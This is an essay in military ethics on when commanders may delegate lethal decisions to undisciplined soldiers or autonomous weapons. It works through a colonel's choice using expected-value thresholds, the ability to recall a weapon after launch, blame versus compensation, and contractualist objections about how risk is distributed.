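# Delegating lethal decisions in war: when commanders are to blame, and when expected moral value can justify the risk

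## What a commander delegates, and what blame for it means

In the ethics of war, delegation means that a commander hands a decision about using force to a delegate, who may be a soldier, an allied force or a machine. Armies have always delegated because people at headquarters cannot see what people at the front can see. Delegation is morally difficult because the delegate may go badly wrong. Soldiers sometimes abuse their authority by deliberately misusing it, and machines malfunction by departing from what people meant them to do. A commander engages in risky delegation when they hand over a decision knowing that the delegate may do grave wrong or cause grave unintended harm.

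Suppose an enemy rocket battery at the edge of a village is shelling a town, and a colonel has three options. She can send the only platoon within reach, whose men looted houses and beat prisoners on their last two operations. She can launch an autonomous weapon, a drone that circles an area until its sensors find a target and then dives on it. In trials, the drone struck the wrong object in two out of a hundred runs. Or she can hold fire, and the shelling will continue.

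Holding fire does not avoid the problem, because people in the town will die as a result. The U.S. Department of Defense takes the same position in its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires designers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and states that this does not mean removing all risk by never attacking anything.

### What changes hands

The colonel's three options differ in how much of the decision she delegates. Duncan MacIntosh, a philosopher at Dalhousie University who defends the use of autonomous weapons, describes the two ends of the range in *Fire and Forget* (2021). A commander can decide that someone will have to die and delegate only the killing to a machine, or she can let the machine decide whether anyone has to die. The second option would require a program so sophisticated that the machine was in effect a moral agent.

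The choice among targets lies between these ends, and most of the current argument about weapons concerns that choice. The legal study *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes the usual working assumption, which is that operators give an autonomous weapon a target profile and it searches its area for objects that match, rather than making up its own list of things to attack.

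If the colonel sends the platoon to silence the battery, she delegates all the decisions about killing to the lieutenant. He chooses whom to shoot and whether to kill a gunner whose hands are half raised. She cannot say in advance who will be killed, how, or when. MacIntosh points out that this is routine in any chain of command, which leaves detailed decisions to those closest to the battle.

The colonel delegates less to the drone than to the lieutenant. The drone picks out launchers that fit the profile and strikes them. The colonel has already decided, for every launcher in the area at once, whether it is worth a life, and nobody reconsiders that decision after launch. So nobody exercises the discretion the lieutenant had to spare the gunner. Whether this is a loss depends on how well the lieutenant would have used that discretion, and this lieutenant has a bad record.

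If she holds fire she hands over nothing, and she answers for the result alone.

In each case she still sets the objective, the area and the time limit, and she may keep the power to recall. American policy requires an autonomous weapon to finish its attacks within a time and area consistent with what commanders and operators intend. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The Department of Defense calls an autonomous weapon "operator-supervised" if it is designed so that a person can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

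The power of recall varies most. The colonel can radio the platoon, though that may do little good with this platoon. MacIntosh observes that nobody can stop a bullet as it reaches the skin. He adds that a commander might deliberately give up the power to recall a drone, since the radio link she would use also gives the enemy a way to take it over. He thinks armies kept too little control over landmines because they laid them with no plan to deactivate them, when anyone could have predicted that the war would end. It was as if the colonel had given the platoon an area but no time limit. In his view, the fault is not the absence of a human being when a mine goes off.

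### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is close to the American definition, but states have not agreed on a single definition for all purposes. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In November 2026, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the treaty's review conference agreed to continue the discussions for another two years and did not open negotiations on binding rules.

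The proposed wordings differ less than this history suggests. It is harder to say when a person, and not the weapon, has selected the target. The Department of Defense considers that an operator who picks out a particular formation of tanks has selected a target, and that a missile that homes in on that formation is only semi-autonomous. An operator who names only a type of tank has not yet selected a target, and a weapon sent to find one is autonomous. The chair of the convention's expert group on the question made the same distinction in a September 2026 session, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. He also recorded the group's understanding that a weapon able to select and attack targets in this way counts as an autonomous weapon, whatever its makers built it for. By either test, the colonel's drone is autonomous if she tells it to find rocket launchers near the village.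 If she designates the four launchers she can see on her screen, it is not operating autonomously, though under the chair's test it would still be an autonomous weapon if it could find targets by itself.

The phrase "fire-and-forget" causes confusion because MacIntosh uses it for autonomous weapons, while the Department of Defense classifies fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous if the operator has chosen their targets.

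A weapon can meet the definition without using artificial intelligence. Sari's example is Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun that entered American service in 1980 and detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles with no input from the crew during the engagement. Phalanx and similar weapons have mostly fired at missiles and aircraft in places with few civilians, but Sari expects machine learning to widen the range of both targets and places.

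A commander who uses a remotely piloted drone is still delegating to a person. The pilot may sit a thousand miles away, but the pilot chooses the target and fires.

Software that only recommends targets is another case, though the distinction is clearer in theory than in practice. An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a publication on security affairs, compares two Ukrainian systems. Avengers analyses drone and camera footage and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, but people validate the targets and the system fires nothing. Octopus is an interceptor drone designed to destroy incoming Russian drones without anyone approving each intercept. Avengers keeps a human "in the loop", meaning that no force is used without a person's authorisation. A human "on the loop" supervises and can override the system, and a human "out of the loop" does neither. Sari adds that the two kinds of system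 differ legally, because an autonomous weapon applies force itself and so falls under the rules governing weapons, while software that recommends targets only informs a person's decision.

But 12,000 a week is more than one a minute, day and night. The essay warns that tired analysts may start to approve whatever the software puts in front of them, though it does not measure how often this happens with Avengers. Where it does, the commander has in effect delegated the choice of targets while formally keeping it. The official position can also be unclear. In *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, NDTV carried a Bloomberg report that American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes future systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

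### Four questions about one order

If the drone hits a farmhouse, or the platoon shoots the farmer, the question of whether the colonel is to blame could mean any of four things.

One question is whether the commander was wrong to delegate, that is, whether she should have done something else. The answer depends on her options and their risks. Philosophers disagree about whether to judge these by the actual facts or by the evidence she had at the time. MacIntosh goes by the evidence. His ideal commander acts on the best information available when she activates the weapon.

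A commander is blameworthy for an act if she deserves moral criticism for it. This depends on what she knew, what she could have found out and why she gave the order; having caused the harm is not enough. The usual grounds are recklessness, which is knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and negligence, which is failing to notice a risk one should have noticed.

Whether a court may punish the colonel depends on the law and on proof. Under the doctrine of superior responsibility, also called command responsibility, courts can punish commanders who had a certain degree of knowledge of their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits the platoon well but the drone badly, because a machine doesn't commit crimes, and a prosecutor would have to build the case on the colonel's own order.

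Finally, someone may owe the farmer's family compensation. A party can owe it without having done anything blameworthy, and in war that party is usually a state.

The answers can come apart completely. Say that the drone's manufacturer falsified the trials, and that the true fault rate was one in five. The colonel had read the test report, asked for a second trial and kept the search area small. Given the true rate, launching was the wrong choice, though MacIntosh, who goes by the evidence, would have to call it permissible and unlucky. She is not blameworthy on either view, and it is hard to see what a court could convict her of. Yet the family has lost its house and some of its members, and either the state that launched the drone or the company that lied about it ought to pay. (The law is less generous than this. Treaty law obliges a state to compensate for violations of the laws of war,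 and an unforeseeable malfunction may not be one, so payment may depend on the state's goodwill.)

A second colonel sends the undisciplined platoon because he hopes it will terrorise the village. The men behave perfectly, take the battery and hurt nobody else. He is blameworthy for what he was trying to bring about, even though sending them may have been the best of the three options. But his subordinates committed no crime that he could be held liable for under superior responsibility, and no villager has a loss to claim compensation for.

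In his footnote on risky delegation, MacIntosh moves between two of these questions, blame and permission. He says commanders arguably do not escape blame if they deliberately give authority to someone they know is likely to commit an atrocity, or hand decisions to a machine whose design makes it highly unpredictable. He then says a commander may be permitted to take the risk if she thinks the odds of disaster are very small relative to the moral gain. Favourable odds might make the delegation permissible, but they would not clear the second colonel of blame, who had such odds but delegated for bad reasons.

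### The rules that bind every delegation

International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, applies to the attack whichever option the colonel takes. Three of its principles come up repeatedly.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection from attack for as long as he does so.

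Necessity permits only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires, and it gives no licence to break the other rules.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause incidental harm to civilians or their property that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.

MacIntosh's one-line summaries of distinction and proportionality are looser than the legal rules. He describes distinction as the principle that combatants should be targeted before civilians. Read literally, this makes civilians a lower-priority target, whereas the law bans attacks on them. He describes proportionality as weighing violence in general against the value of the objective, but the legal rule counts harm to civilians and civilian property, not to enemy soldiers.

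The law also requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. A lieutenant can look again before he fires, but with the drone it is unclear when the checking must be complete. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes these rules, suggests that the operator must finish it before launch. Sari argues instead that the duty concerns the actual object the weapon will strike, which nobody has yet identified at launch, so part of the duty necessarily remains unmet at that point. This also makes proportionality harder to judge, since one must know what the target is before weighing the harm that comes with striking it.

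How much this troubles the colonel depends on what the drone is looking for. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to ordinary use before the weapon strikes. A tank or a warship does not change in this way, and the ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to target only such objects. A rocket launcher surely belongs with them, so the colonel's drone is close to the easiest case. Searching for the crew instead would make it close to the hardest, because the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including attacks on soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender.

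The legal rules rest on the moral idea of liability. A person is liable to attack when he has lost the right not to be attacked, so that attacking him does him no wrong. The crew firing rockets into the town is liable on almost any account, at least until its members surrender, but the villagers are not. MacIntosh calls anyone liable whom it is morally permissible or obligatory to harm, which obscures the difference between losing a right and having it overridden. In some terrible case, it might be permissible to kill one villager to save several hundred townspeople, but killing her would still override her right to live, because she would not have lost it. The colonel faces this kind of choice because the people most exposed to a bad platoon or a faulty drone are not liable to attack.

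Four positions differ on whether a commander may expose people to the risk of delegating lethal decisions to an autonomous weapon. MacIntosh holds that she may if delegating has a high enough expected moral value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's moral value multiplied by its probability. Others hold that a high total is not enough, and that she must be able to justify the risk to each person who bears it. A third group argues that when an autonomous weapon does serious wrong, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible, and that it is wrong to use a weapon that leaves this responsibility gap. The last position is that killing people may not be delegated to a machine at all, however reliable it is.

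## The view that expected moral value can justify risky delegation

In a footnote, MacIntosh qualifies his defence of commanders who leave the details of killing to others. He says a commander who knowingly relies on someone likely to commit an atrocity is arguably still to blame, even if an atrocity would be convenient at that point in the war. But she may delegate great violence if it is necessary and proportionate. She might even delegate it to a soldier who could lose his mind, or to a machine with a dangerous flaw, if the odds of disaster are small enough.

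He says little more about it, and he hedges with "arguably" and "might". The footnote relies on an assumption he makes elsewhere in the paper but doesn't argue for, that a rational and moral commander chooses whichever action has the highest expected moral value. A proper defence would have to explain why we should judge a gamble by its odds rather than its outcome, and how good those odds must be.

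### Why the odds matter and not the result

Philosophers often defend this way of judging with a medical example that Frank Jackson gave in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991), reworking an idea of Donald Regan's. In a later version, a doctor called Jill is treating John for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug B would partially cure him. One of drugs A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. If she does nothing, he will never recover.

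This version comes from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, and Holly Smith gives his numbers in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (2011). A complete cure is worth 50, a partial cure 40, permanent illness 0 and death −100. Drugs A and C each have an even chance of producing 50 or −100, so each has an expected value of −25. Drug B is worth 40.

Suppose drug A is the one that cures. If we judge by results, Jill ought to give John drug A. Yet most people think she ought to give him drug B, although she knows that one of the other drugs would do him more good. Because this is certain, anyone who judges by results must say that Jill is sure to act wrongly if she gives drug B, which is what a careful doctor would do.

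Zimmerman calls judging by results the Objective View. He prefers the Prospective View, on which a person ought to do whatever is most reasonable given the evidence available to her. He also rejects a Subjective View, on which she ought to do whatever she believes is best, because it would make a vile act right if she sincerely believed in it. The same objection applies to MacIntosh's footnote, which requires only that the commander "thinks" the odds of disaster are small. An officer with blind faith in his drone would always pass that test. Elsewhere MacIntosh has the commander act on the best information available, and he needs that stricter standard here too.

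G. E. Moore defended the Objective View by separating blame from wrongdoing. If a driver pulls out of a side road without slowing down, and the main road happens to be empty, Moore would say that the driver may well be to blame but did nothing wrong. Zimmerman (2007), in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, thinks this reply fails against Jackson's example, which he retells with roads instead of drugs. A doctor is driving to a patient. Route A takes 30 minutes. One of routes B and C takes 25 minutes and the other takes two hours, but she doesn't know which. Zimmerman thinks she clearly ought to take route A. Moore's distinction doesn't help much here, because it would make the sensible choice a wrong with an excuse, and one the doctor commits deliberately.

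Smith objects that the same reasoning would also defeat the Prospective View. She imagines a doctor called Harry whose patient has a tremor. If he does nothing, the worst outcome is that the tremor continues and the patient loses the use of a foot. Either of two treatments might leave her without the use of a hand, which is much worse. Harry has no idea of the probabilities, but a reliable senior colleague tells him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would do nothing anyway, to rule out the loss of a hand. Harry would then be deliberately doing wrong by the standard of the Prospective View, just as Jill does by the standard of the Objective View. Smith concludes that Zimmerman's argument cannot establish any single account of what people ought to do, not that doctors should always avoid the worst outcome.

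This weakens MacIntosh's position less than Zimmerman's. Smith agrees that Jill ought, in some sense, to give drug B. A commander who has usable odds can likewise rely on them without claiming that "ought" has only one meaning. Harry, however, has no odds, and a commander with an untested machine may be in the same position. Whether she can estimate the odds is a separate problem.

The bigger gap in MacIntosh's argument is that Jackson's example supports judging choices by the evidence but doesn't show that people must maximise expected value. A doctor who simply refused to risk a patient's life over a skin complaint would also choose drug B. In 2007, Zimmerman left open whether people must maximise expected value. According to a review of his later book, *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, he holds that people ought to choose their "best bet", which is often but not always the option with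 the highest expected value. So a commander could accept Zimmerman's view, give extra weight to avoiding catastrophe, and refuse some gambles that MacIntosh would allow.

### Blame when the gamble turns out unexpectedly

If the colonel launches on good evidence and for good reasons, but her drone hits a farmhouse, she is not blameworthy. Zimmerman would say she did what she ought to have done, while Moore would say she did wrong but has an excuse.

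A captain has an untested drone to use against an enemy rocket battery, and its maker has warned him that the software confuses rocket launchers with tractors. The battery isn't firing and a better drone is an hour away, but he can't be bothered to wait. He launches, the drone destroys the battery, and nobody else is hurt. Moore could say that the captain did the right thing and still deserves blame for it. Zimmerman would say that he acted wrongly. In Zimmerman's example, a doctor tosses a coin between routes B and C and happens to get the fast road. The patient is treated sooner, but Zimmerman thinks the patient would be right to be angry, because the doctor violated his rights by taking the gamble. By the same reasoning, the captain wronged the villagers he put at risk, even though none of them was hurt.

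People who disagree about what a commander ought to do can still agree about whom to blame. In practice, an army that investigates only disasters will question the colonel and leave the captain alone, even though the captain is the one who deserves criticism.

Good luck doesn't excuse carelessness either. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), Zimmerman imagines Jill throwing a cloth over the three drugs and picking one at random. She acts unreasonably even if she picks the best one. A commander who launches without opening the test report does much the same, even if the report would have reassured her. Zimmerman allows that people can have duties about what evidence they gather, so the commander's fault may lie in her earlier failure to read the report.

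Evidence from one setting may also be worthless in another. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Erich Riesen argues for developing these weapons, but he says that a commander who knowingly releases one in a situation its makers did not design it for is culpable if innocent people die. If the colonel's drone was tested in open desert, she can infer little from a 2% fault rate there about its fault rate in an orchard.

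### How small the odds have to be

MacIntosh requires the odds of disaster to be very small relative to the moral gain. Taken literally, this compares a probability with a value, which are different kinds of quantity. His definition of expected value is enough to work out the correct requirement.

Let G be the value of success, L the cost of failure, V the value of the best alternative and p the probability of failure. If success and failure are the only possible outcomes, the expected value of delegating is (1 − p)G − pL. Delegating is better than the alternative only if

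(1 − p)G − pL > V

which rearranges to

**p < (G − V) / (G + L)**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the colonel assigns a value of 40 to silencing the battery and −200 to striking a farmhouse. Her best alternative, holding fire and getting the townspeople into cellars, is worth 10. The threshold is then 30/240, or 12.5%, and her drone's fault rate of 2% is well below it. If the nearest building were instead a full school, and striking it had a value of −1,000, the threshold would fall to 30/1,040, or about 2.9%, and her drone would still be below it. A drone that failed 5% of the time would be acceptable near the farmhouse but not near the school.

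The threshold also depends on the alternative, as these invented cases show:

| Value of success (G) | Cost of failure (L) | Value of best alternative (V) | Highest acceptable probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 200 | 10 | 12.5% |
| 40 | 1,000 | 10 | 2.9% |
| 40 | 200 | 30 | 4.2% |
| 40 | 200 | −60 | 41.7% |

Calling the odds of disaster small therefore doesn't show whether delegation is justified. A 5% chance is low enough in the first and last rows but too high in the other two.

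Even if the expected gain from delegating outweighs the expected loss, delegating is unjustified when another option has a higher expected value. In the farmhouse case, if the drone fails 15% of the time, launching it has an expected value of 34 − 30, or 4. Using the cellars has an expected value of 10, so the commander ought to use them instead.

In the last row, where holding fire would be a disaster for the town, the colonel may launch a drone that fails four times in ten. MacIntosh's demand for very small odds is therefore stricter than his own theory requires. Many people will think this result is wrong, because the villagers would be running a large risk for the sake of other people, and the formula doesn't account for whether that is fair to them.

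The formula also fits badly with what MacIntosh says about atrocities. Suppose a platoon has a 50% chance of massacring villagers, and a massacre has a value of -200. If the alternative is worth 10, sending the platoon has the higher expected value whenever success is worth more than 220. MacIntosh could reply that no commander may send men she expects to commit a massacre, however much is at stake. That rule would be sensible, but it doesn't follow from expected value, so he would need another argument for it.

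Another objection is that nobody can put numbers on these things. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter on the ethics of military command, Lukas Filler argues that proportionality is not a mathematical output, because an algorithm can estimate the physical damage to a religious site but not the cultural or spiritual injury. The numbers above are indeed made up, but a commander can use the formula without precise values. With a 2% fault rate, and with success and the alternative still worth 40 and 10, launching remains the better choice unless the value of failure is below −1,460. The colonel therefore only has to judge whether hitting the wrong building would be more than about 36 times as bad as silencing the battery would be good. She can probably answer that for a farmhouse, but may not be able to for a crowded school. Jill's case is similar, since drug B remains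 the best choice across a wide range of plausible values.

### Comparing the machine with the soldier

The best alternative to a machine is often a soldier. If both would do the same good when they succeed and the same harm when they fail, the commander should choose whichever is less likely to fail.

MacIntosh usually argues in this comparative way. He thinks the many people who want "meaningful human control" over weapons want the wrong thing. He cares about "meaningful moral control", which means that the right thing happens, whoever or whatever brings it about. Given a choice between a bad person who would kill someone undeserving and a good robot that would kill only the deserving, he says, we would pick the robot. The example shows that human control is not valuable in every case, but it doesn't help the colonel much, because MacIntosh stipulates that the robot is good, and she has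 to find out whether hers is.

In an earlier paper, *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, MacIntosh (2016) gives a more realistic comparison. He imagines a government that is tempted to arm one side in a civil war but fears that these allies, given their history of religious conflict, will use the weapons to take revenge on the other side. It might do better to send autonomous weapons that it has programmed itself. Both options are risky delegations. MacIntosh argues that we should accept machines that do a job at least as well as fallible people, just as we keep the justice system even though it makes mistakes.

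The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), bases a similar argument on civilian deaths. Soldiers commit atrocities out of revenge, fear, frustration, poor training and sometimes pleasure, and he doubts that better training or stricter law will end this. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It can combine information from more sensors than a person can. It also need not fall into scenario fulfilment, where people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin notes that people have blamed this failing for the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He argues that if robots could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, using them would save innocent lives and might even be a moral imperative.

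The argument depends on that "if". Arkin says that his laboratory had built only a prototype, tested in simulation, and that robots would surpass soldiers "not soon and not easily". He also supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology met international standards. In a later *Counterpoint*, Arkin calls the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable", but he would confine the weapons to specialised missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. Robert Sparrow, a critic of autonomous weapons, concedes in *Robots and respect* (2016) that the ethical case for them in restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged, though he still finds something wrong with their use.

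Arkin's standard is incomplete, however, because a machine that behaves better than soldiers might still be too dangerous to use. Suppose that the platoon would harm villagers on 30% of such operations and the drone on 20%. The drone is better, but both rates are above the 12.5% threshold given by the farmhouse numbers, so the colonel should hold fire. She has to compare the drone with not attacking, as well as with the soldiers she would otherwise send.

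Filler considers the opposite mistake of refusing a machine that would have done less harm. Suppose a commander could use a more precise and tightly constrained AI system that has had less testing, but she chooses a slower or less discriminating human process because it is more predictable. Filler argues that abstaining doesn't make her innocent, because she accepts foreseeable and avoidable harm "for the sake of moral safety". The expected-value view clearly supports this, since keeping to the familiar method is also a choice that may kill people.

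Filler adds that a commander may not use a system, however sophisticated, if nobody can reliably understand how it will behave in the conditions of use. This limit is only just compatible with his previous claim. A new system can be well understood without a long combat record, but in practice the lack of experience often makes it harder to predict as well. A commander could therefore cite the limit to refuse nearly anything new.

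MacIntosh considers a robot that is learning to make moral decisions and that an army has to test in a live battle. He thinks letting it learn may have a higher expected value than letting a person intervene, because the army can copy what it learns into other robots and get better decisions in many later battles. In the formula, those later benefits increase G and so raise the acceptable probability of failure. But the people near the robot during its first battle would face a greater risk so that strangers could be safer in a later war. I would expect them to object, and MacIntosh's calculation contains no answer to that objection.

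### Calling the weapon back

A commander may also have a chance to change her mind after launch. MacIntosh's main opponent on this point is the legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell, who argues that a person must make the decision immediately before a weapon kills, because that is the last moment to reconsider. She thinks leaving a person out at that point abdicates responsibility for the death. MacIntosh compares that moment to the last phone call to a governor who could stop an execution.

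MacIntosh replies that reconsidering can make a decision worse, and that a commander can sometimes foresee this. She may understand the situation best when she plans, before the confusion of battle, or she may expect the immediate horror to distract her from a greater long-term good. Suppose the colonel knows she will want to call back the drone once its camera shows her the gunners' faces. She took this into account when she launched the drone, so her pity gives her no new reason to call it back.

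MacIntosh does agree that the commander should reconsider if she learns new facts, for example if the camera shows forty children sheltering beside the launcher. If she cannot recall the weapon but it will take a long time to arrive, she may have to warn the people in its path.

MacIntosh also discusses an objection he draws from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. A commander may learn something about morality in the act itself, because she may be right about the number of deaths and still discover that killing is more terrible than she had thought. MacIntosh accepts that this can happen, and that armies should not make a weapon impossible to recall when they have reason to expect such a lesson. But he thinks an experienced commander often knows the horror already. He also argues that the mere possibility of being mistaken should not stop her, because every decision carries that possibility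 and she would never be able to act. And she can still learn afterwards, by visiting the scene and talking to witnesses and relatives.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a person must always reconsider, but a weaker reason for giving up the power to reconsider. The colonel's camera shows her both the faces and the children, so cutting the link to protect herself from pity would also keep her from learning about the children.

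She can estimate what the link is worth. Suppose it would let her stop half of the drone's failures in time and fall back on the cellars. With a 2% fault rate, this is worth about 2 near the farmhouse and about 10 near the school. Every time pity or jamming makes her abandon a sound attack, she loses 30. So near the farmhouse she should keep the link unless it would spoil more than about 7% of her attacks, while near the school she should keep it unless it would spoil about a third of them. (If the enemy could use the link to turn the drone on the town, the cost would be far higher, and MacIntosh would be right to worry.)

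MacIntosh's argument is least convincing about threats. Suppose the colonel tells the crew she will launch at noon unless they withdraw. The threat works only if they believe she won't reconsider, so MacIntosh thinks it may be rational for her to commit herself to launching. But if they haven't moved by noon, the threat has failed, and if launching would then do more harm than good, expected value seems to count against it. MacIntosh admits that his rationale is widely contested. He answers that a commander who adopts a strategy comes to care about carrying it out. This may explain why she would launch, but it doesn't show that she should, and the villagers have no reason to accept a change in her desires as a justification.

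Finally, MacIntosh would be content to let a robot do the reconsidering if it could detect that the moral situation had changed and abort its own attack, because he cares more about getting the right decision than about who makes it.

### What the commander owes the victims

Suppose the colonel had good evidence, launched for good reasons and kept watching, but the drone still killed the farmer's family. On Zimmerman's account of rights, she didn't violate the family's rights. If I borrow your book and return it by the most reliable delivery service, which then loses it, I have failed to satisfy your interest in getting it back. But I haven't violated your right, because you had a right only to my choosing the option with the best prospect of returning it. Likewise, the family had a right only to the colonel making the best choice on her evidence, which she did.

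The comparison is not quite fair to the family, because I sent the book for your benefit and Zimmerman's doctor chooses a road for her patient's benefit, but the colonel launched the drone to save the town. Zimmerman can describe what is troubling about this, since he distinguishes acts that are wrong overall from acts that are wrong in some respect, which he calls "prima facie" wrong. Holding fire would have given the farmer's family a better prospect of survival, so launching was wrong in that respect even though it was right overall. Plausibly, the colonel owes something for this, just as I would owe you a new fence if I rightly drove through yours to avoid hitting a child.

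Filler discusses this as "dirty hands", the idea that a leader may have to do harm to prevent greater harm and that this never makes the harm morally clean. Following the political theorist Michael Walzer, he claims that leaders who rightly use violence remain responsible for the "moral remainder" it leaves. In his view, guilt and hesitation are signs that a commander takes her responsibility seriously, and they help to restrain her next time.

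Filler also applies the phrase "dirty hands" to the commander who refuses the better machine, which seems to me a mistake. Dirty hands are a problem for people who made the right choice, and she made the wrong one if she could have avoided the harm and had no good reason not to.

It is less clear that the colonel ought to feel guilty. Someone who accepts the expected-value view can say that guilt is appropriate only for wrongdoing, and that the colonel should feel deep regret instead. But this disagreement needn't affect what she does. MacIntosh recommends that commanders visit the scene and interview relatives in order to learn, and the colonel also owes this to the family. She should find out how the victims died, tell the survivors that she gave the order and why, and press her government to compensate them. She should also stop using the drone until she knows whether the failure was bad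 luck or a sign that the trials were wrong. Filler warns against the excuse that the system had certified the risk as acceptable. The colonel should not offer that excuse to the family, because she accepted the risk herself.

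## The view that the risk must be justifiable to each person who bears it

The expected-value test lets the colonel launch a drone that fails four times in ten if holding fire would be bad enough for the town. A villager who lives beside the battery could fairly ask why the town's gain is a reason for her to run that risk. Her question matters under the many moral theories that philosophers call non-aggregative. Under these theories, some harms to a person cannot be justified by benefits to others, however large the total.

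Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that a non-aggregative theory can permit some autonomous weapons, even though they will sometimes kill the wrong people. They agree with Arkin that armies may use such weapons, but they don't rely on his argument that fewer people would die overall. They think just war theory doesn't treat total welfare as decisive, so they ask whether the weapons distribute risk fairly.

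### How reliable a weapon has to be

Simpson and Müller use the example of a bridge. Engineers cannot build one that no flood could bring down, and a society that tried would spend money it could use better elsewhere. Somebody therefore has to decide how reliable the bridge must be, and Simpson and Müller call this required reliability the tolerance level. It depends on the cost of construction, the value of the bridge, the expected losses from a collapse and who would bear them. It usually takes the form of a list of conditions. For example, the bridge might have to last 100 years, in temperatures between −20 and 50°C, carrying vehicles of up to five tons.

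If the bridge collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and so probably is the official who inspected it. If the legal standard was too lax and the engineer had no reason to suspect this, the responsibility is public. But if the bridge met a proper standard and a once-in-300-years rain swept it away, nobody is to blame for the deaths.

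It is harder to tell whether a drug has met its tolerance level. Suppose mefloquine, which protects against malaria, ought to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. If Andy takes it and hallucinates, his case doesn't show whether the drug is safe enough. Regulators have to count the side effects across all patients and compare them with the protection the drug gives. The company knows its product will harm some people, so Simpson and Müller consider the company responsible for the harm, and it may owe Andy compensation. But the company isn't blameworthy as long as the drug is as reliable as it ought to be.

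Autonomous weapons resemble the drug. One strike on a farmhouse doesn't show whether the colonel's drone was reliable enough to use. Simpson and Müller say public authorities must set the tolerance level, test the weapons and license them, and are to blame for deaths that result from a failure to regulate. Engineers must build the weapons to the required standard. Commanders must use them only within the specified limits, and are to blame for the resulting deaths if they don't.

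Even if everyone does their part, the drone may kill a farmer, and nobody will be to blame. Simpson and Müller suggest that a possible tolerance level is a robot attacking one civilian for every 100 combatants.

They describe the blameless killings as those that happen "outside the tolerance level", which is confusing. The phrase suits the bridge, where the level is a list of conditions and the flood exceeded them. But for a drug or a drone, the level is a rate, and someone should withdraw a drug or drone that exceeds it. They need to say that a death is blameless if the drone met the required rate and everyone followed the rules for its use.

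### Infringing a right without violating it

Simpson and Müller argue that killing the farmer could be nobody's fault, even though he had a right not to be attacked. They use a distinction from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. We infringe a person's right when we act against it, and we violate it only if we also ought not to have done so. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers and you can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. If turning it is permissible, you infringe the one worker's right to live but don't violate it. Simpson and Müller hold that a killing in war is unjust only if it violates the victim's right.

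Simpson and Müller's view explains what the colonel owes better than Zimmerman's does. On Zimmerman's account, the farmer's family had a right only to have the colonel make the best choice given her evidence. Simpson and Müller hold that the family had a right not to be killed and that the drone infringed it, which makes it easier to see why somebody should compensate the survivors even though nobody did wrong.

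But we can't use the distinction to show that the killing was permissible, because we can call the farmer's death an infringement only after we have shown that the army was entitled to use a drone that sometimes kills farmers.

### The case for perfection, and the reply

Simpson and Müller set out an argument that the tolerance level should be so strict that only perfect reliability would do. The civilians haven't agreed to the risk, gain nothing from it, and can't be compensated for losing their lives. The army that sends robots also protects its own soldiers by moving the danger onto foreign civilians. They imagine the world of *The Wind in the Willows* if only Toads owned cars and every other animal walked. Someone, usually a Toad, would be to blame whenever a car ran over a pedestrian.

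Simpson and Müller make the argument precise by drawing on James Lenman's *Contractualism and risk imposition* (2008). Contractualism is the theory that an act is right only if we could justify it to every person it affects. Lenman imagines 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying unless the government intervenes, and compares two policies, E and F. Simpson and Müller add two more, G and H.

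| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for all 20 million | 10 |

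F is much better than E if we count only expected deaths. But F makes a million people five times more likely to die than if the government had done nothing, in order to make everyone else safer. Lenman's Precaution Thesis requires anyone who imposes a risk to take all reasonable precautions, in a way that each affected person has reason to accept. He describes this as "aiming any precautions we take at the safety of each affected person". F violates the thesis because it includes no precautions on behalf of the people in the unlucky million.

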